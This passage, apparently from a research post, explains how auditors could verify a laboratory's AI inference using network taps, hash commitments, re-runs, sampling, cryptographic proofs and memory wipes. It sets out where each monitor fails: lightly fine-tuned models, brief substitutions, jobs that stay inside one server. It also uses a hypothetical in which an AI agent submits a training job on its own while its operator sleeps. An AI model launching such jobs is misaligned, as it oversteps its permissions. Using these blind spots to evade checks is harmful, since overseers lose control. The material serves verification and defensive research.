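The laboratory also needs protection from the verifier. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could recover that token by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

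The sender can freely choose the values of some packet fields, and packet timing also varies, so either could carry information that the hashes don't cover. Besides recording traffic, the device therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The laboratory and the verifier each commit to a number, then both reveal them, and the device combines the two so that neither side chooses the random numbers alone. If the laboratory's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the device uses 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ.

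Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips streaming answers at full speed for a year would produce 1,260 petabytes of traffic, and that the hard drives to hold it would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Under the same assumptions, the example laboratory would produce about one petabyte in its month, which would fit on 37 drives costing about €18,500.

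### How a changed model would show up

Suppose the laboratory retrained the assistant on day 12 and used the changed version to answer the request on day 14. By the time the verifier picks the hash, the laboratory has four options, and none of them hides the change:

| What the laboratory submits | What the facility finds |
|---|---|
| The registered weights and the real answer | The re-run gives a different answer |
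| The changed weights and the real answer | The weights don't match the root hash |
| The registered weights and a corrected answer | The packets don't match the stored hash |
| An admission that another model answered | The record contradicts the identity claim |

The first row holds only if the change altered the sampled answer. A lightly retrained model gives many of the same answers as the original, and re-running a sample on which the two agree won't detect the change.

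The recorded traffic can also help check the launch claim. When an AI agent submits a job, the model writes the command in an answer and the scaffold carries it out. With the scaffold on the far side of the cable, the command has to pass the tap. For job 4620, the auditor could ask for the traffic from just before 03:22 on day 14 and see that the assistant had written the submission command while Hansen was asleep. The method fails if the agent was using another company's model, or if the command was in a script that another program ran later.

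Such a job would barely change totals like the share of computing power that goes to training, which Cankaya considers insufficient. If all the permitted experiments in the laboratory's ledger were training, they would account for 18.06% of the month's chip-hours. An AI-launched job of 80 chip-hours would raise that to 18.07%.

### Why a re-run gives different numbers

Comparing the two answers is hard because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each sum is 1.004 and rounds down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. AI chips keep more digits, but they add a great many numbers, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing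 together.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

Their own method avoids that drift by feeding the reported answer back into the model and asking, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. It also requires the laboratory to record the seed, the starting value from which the software generates its random numbers. A model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds a random number to each, and the token with the highest total wins. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same random numbers:

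| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.10 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| blue | 1.60 | 0.89 | 2.49 |
| green | 2.30 | −0.70 | 1.60 |

The verifier would choose "red". If the laboratory reported "blue", the gap would be 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it reported "green", the gap would be 0.90, which rounding would explain poorly. Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with honest runs.

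The method was tested on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between the original model and a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. It also reportedly detected 8-bit rounding within a few thousand tokens. A second version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit rounding, because the laboratory also saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. The fingerprint shows that the text and the internal values fit together, but not that the model chose the text, so the two versions work best together.

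Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a related statistical test on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. It estimates how likely an honest server using the same seed would be to produce each token, given ordinary rounding noise. According to Cankaya and colleagues' summary, for one 30-billion-weight model the test leaves less than 0.5% of the information in its tokens open to undetected manipulation, at one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. This figure limits deviations in the output, but it can't be converted into the smallest change in weights that the test would detect.

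Even one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would produce about 15 false alarms in 250 honest answers of 600 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, re-ran honest answers from four models and found that 0.40–1.75% of tokens differed, so 41–87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. When they applied Rinberg and colleagues' test and raised the alarm at the first token in its worst category, nearly every series of 250 honest answers triggered a false alarm.

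Their remedy is to pool the evidence. Say that 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch with a wide gap. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch, and by 0.8 after each answer without one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If half of the answers began to show wide mismatches, the score would typically pass 200, the alarm level, after about 13 answers. The full method averages seven such scores and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. It produced none in the tests. The guarantee lapses if the prompts or the software drift away from those used for calibration, so the auditor would have to recalibrate when the researchers' work changed.

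Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, takes a different approach and tries to reproduce the rounding itself. He found that repeated runs gave identical numbers whenever the conditions were the same. The exceptions came from certain programs for compressed weights, in which parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order. The laboratory would therefore have to avoid such programs and record five things:

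- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the servers use
- how the servers divide the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The verifier doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip types. On a model with 4 billion weights, it predicted tens of millions of intermediate values exactly. It failed on some short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary method that the program doesn't imitate.

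An exact match also helps with compute accounting. The number of requests in a batch can affect the rounding, so a laboratory that secretly added work to the assistant's batches would risk a mismatch.

In principle, exact comparison exposes any weight change that alters the recorded values. Cankaya did not test this directly. The nearest result is that two different 4-bit versions of one model were easy to tell apart, even on a different type of chip. But making a 4-bit version rounds every weight, and a small adapter could affect far fewer tokens. Neither he nor Karvonen and colleagues tried a lightly fine-tuned model or one with a few edited weights, which are the changes that auditors of a frozen assistant most need to catch. Exact comparison looks like the safer choice for verifying a freeze, but it covers only inference. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order,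 although developers can choose alternatives that don't.

### How many samples the verifier needs

If a share p of the requests breaks the rule and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks and p = 0.1%, the probability is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. With p = 0.001%, it is only about 3%. The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so a data centre a hundred times larger needs no more checks to rule out the same share.

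Violations that produce either share could happen in the example laboratory. According to the ledger, the assistant used 520,000 chip-hours, which is about 90 copies running all month on eight chips each. If a different model replaced all 90 copies for forty minutes, it would answer about 0.1% of the month's requests. If it replaced one copy for the same forty minutes, it would answer about 0.001%. The table assumes that the assistant receives 100 million requests in the month and that a re-run always exposes a violation.

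| Violation | Requests affected | 3,000 checks | 300,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies replaced for 40 minutes | About 100,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| One copy replaced for 40 minutes | About 1,000 | 3% | 95% |
| One request answered by another model | 1 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Checking more samples takes little compute. Cankaya cites usage data with an average of about 6,000 tokens per request, including the answer. Re-running 300,000 such requests on a model with 70 billion weights takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 175 of the laboratory's 720,000 chip-hours. This assumes that the facility runs each finished answer through the model in one pass, as Karvonen and colleagues do. Exact repetition with the original batches would take longer, and imitating the chips on ordinary processors would add at least a factor of ten.

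To check the launch claim, the verifier should examine every recorded answer that contains a command to the scheduler, not just a sample. The MIRI draft allows this because the facility can run any program on the stored traffic, including AI inspectors that search for forbidden uses. The facility can also re-examine old traffic when better software becomes available.

### Proofs instead of a sealed facility

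A laboratory may refuse to put its weights into a room that contains the verifier's computers. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that weights matching the registered commitment produce the recorded answer to a given request. Cankaya treats this as a fallback until the proofs require less computation.

The standard reference point is zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would occupy one chip for 28 days, which is acceptable. Catching the replacement of one copy would require 300,000 proofs, which would take about 67,000 chip-hours, or 9% of the laboratory's monthly total.

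Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token on a 32-billion-weight model, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. At Sable's rate, zkLLM's 803 seconds would fall to between 13 and 20. Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip, and Sable does not yet hide the weights, which was the reason for using a proof. The paper reports a similar speed, 0.56 picoseconds per active weight and token, for FlashProve, another new system, which is zero-knowledge and so does hide the weights. If that rate held for the assistant, 3,000 proofs would take about 200 chip-hours, compared with fewer than two for re-running the same requests.

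Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to a hash tree of the whole computation, then opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-weight model, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for the same model. However, each proof reveals the weights along the opened paths, which a secretive laboratory might not accept. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of sampled layers for models of up to 70 billion weights. It comes from TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method in its own network.

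Proofs also have the rounding problem. Most work with whole numbers, and zkLLM only approximates some of the model's functions, so the proven result can differ slightly from what the chips computed. Cankaya says that imitating a chip's rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof is an open problem.

### Work that never crosses the cable

A tap records what enters and leaves the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent hidden work inside the cluster, and is meant to stop the results from getting out unnoticed. That may be enough for a treaty, since a secret model is of little use if nobody outside can obtain it or its answers, but it isn't enough for the launch claim, because a job launched by the AI would make that claim false even if nobody used the result.

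Re-running helps indirectly, because the verified requests must have taken a certain amount of chip time, which limits the time left for anything else. But this is compute accounting again, and the 29-chip-hour fine-tuning job would fit well within its uncertainty.

More taps inside the cluster would record traffic from training that spans several servers. But the internal network carries far more data than the outside link, and a job on eight chips can stay within one server, where these taps would miss it. Observing that job directly would require examining the chips themselves, for example with Shavit's snapshots.

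Another option is to wipe the memory and prove that nothing survived. The verifier fills a server's entire memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If anything else is still in memory, there isn't room for all the random data. Suppose a 200 MB adapter remains in a chip's 80 GB of memory, displacing 0.25% of the data. Each request has a 0.25% chance of hitting a missing piece, so by the sampling formula 1,200 requests will reveal the gap with 95% probability.

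This works only if the server can't fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. The simplest safeguard is to disconnect it from its neighbours. The alternative is a strict time limit, because a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to get data from another server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can measure this difference reliably.

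The MIRI draft estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in disks would take hours. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments. According to one reader, its first test took about 24 hours for a single rack and left more than 100 TB unwiped. Servers without built-in disks would avoid the slowest step.

For a frozen assistant, the servers could reload only the registered weights after each wipe. A nightly wipe would erase any changed copy before it could be used for long, but it would not reveal that a four-hour training job had run that afternoon.

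### Telling cheating from malfunction

A failed check can have several causes, and the MIRI design separates three kinds of failure:

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The laboratory can't produce data that match the stored hash | It has failed the check |
| The data match, but the re-run gives a different answer | The manifest is wrong, the equipment failed, or another model answered |
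| The computers in the facility disagree with each other | No verdict leaves, and both sides investigate |

The second row is the difficult one. An auditor could start by opening more samples from the same servers and hour. A stray memory error should affect one answer or one chip, while a changed model should cause mismatches in many answers, across all the chips that ran it, until somebody removed it. A wrong software version in the manifest would look like a changed model at first, but the re-runs should match once the laboratory supplied the right version. This procedure is poor at detecting a substitution that lasted only a few requests.

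Auditors should also track missing answers, because a laboratory could withhold a record and blame a broken chip. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example laboratory should have about 14 failures in the month. An auditor who counted 60 would have good reason to examine the broken machines.

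Cankaya proposes testing the whole system before deployment to learn which false alarms it produces and why. The two sides would also agree in advance on escalating steps for deciding whether a problem was an error or intentional. He does not specify the steps, which he considers partly a political question. They would be easier to settle for a company audit, where a regulator can impose them, than between two governments. The agreement also has to limit how many faults the verifier's equipment may have, because a device rigged to fail could leak one bit of the laboratory's secrets with each failure.

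### What exists so far

Many of the parts are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, recorded its trading network with 60 tapping devices. Optical splitters are ordinary products. Karvonen and colleagues have released their checking software for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and Cankaya has released his imitation of the chips' rounding.

Nobody has built the complete system. The Oxford device exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, while the example laboratory would send about 3,200 at full output. Other researchers have used a programmable network switch to clean packets at much higher speeds, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would need simpler circuits that are harder to sabotage, and no one has made those. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a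 small team of engineers for a few months.

Running costs are less certain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. One implementation of software that rounds the same way regardless of batch size cut throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its version. Recording the batch sizes avoids that slowdown, but readers of the draft doubt that every company's software will allow it. They also worry that the sealed facility could leak algorithmic secrets, which can be short enough to send through a very slow channel. Another reader objected that the design is useless against a government that builds a data centre in secret. Cankaya agreed, and leaves chip tracking to other measures.

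He describes the design as a working draft with an under-developed threat model. It is also mainly for inference. Recording a large training run would require either a sealed perimeter around the whole run or taps on the fast internal network, and engineers are still testing whether simple splitters can work there.

A company audit could begin with a simpler setup. The example laboratory could route the assistant's traffic through one cable fitted with the auditor's own tap, record the seeds and batch sizes, and set aside a few of its own chips for re-runs under the auditor's supervision. Before relying on the results, the auditor should have the laboratory slightly fine-tune a copy of the assistant, mix the copy's answers into the recorded traffic, and measure how many re-runs it takes to find them.
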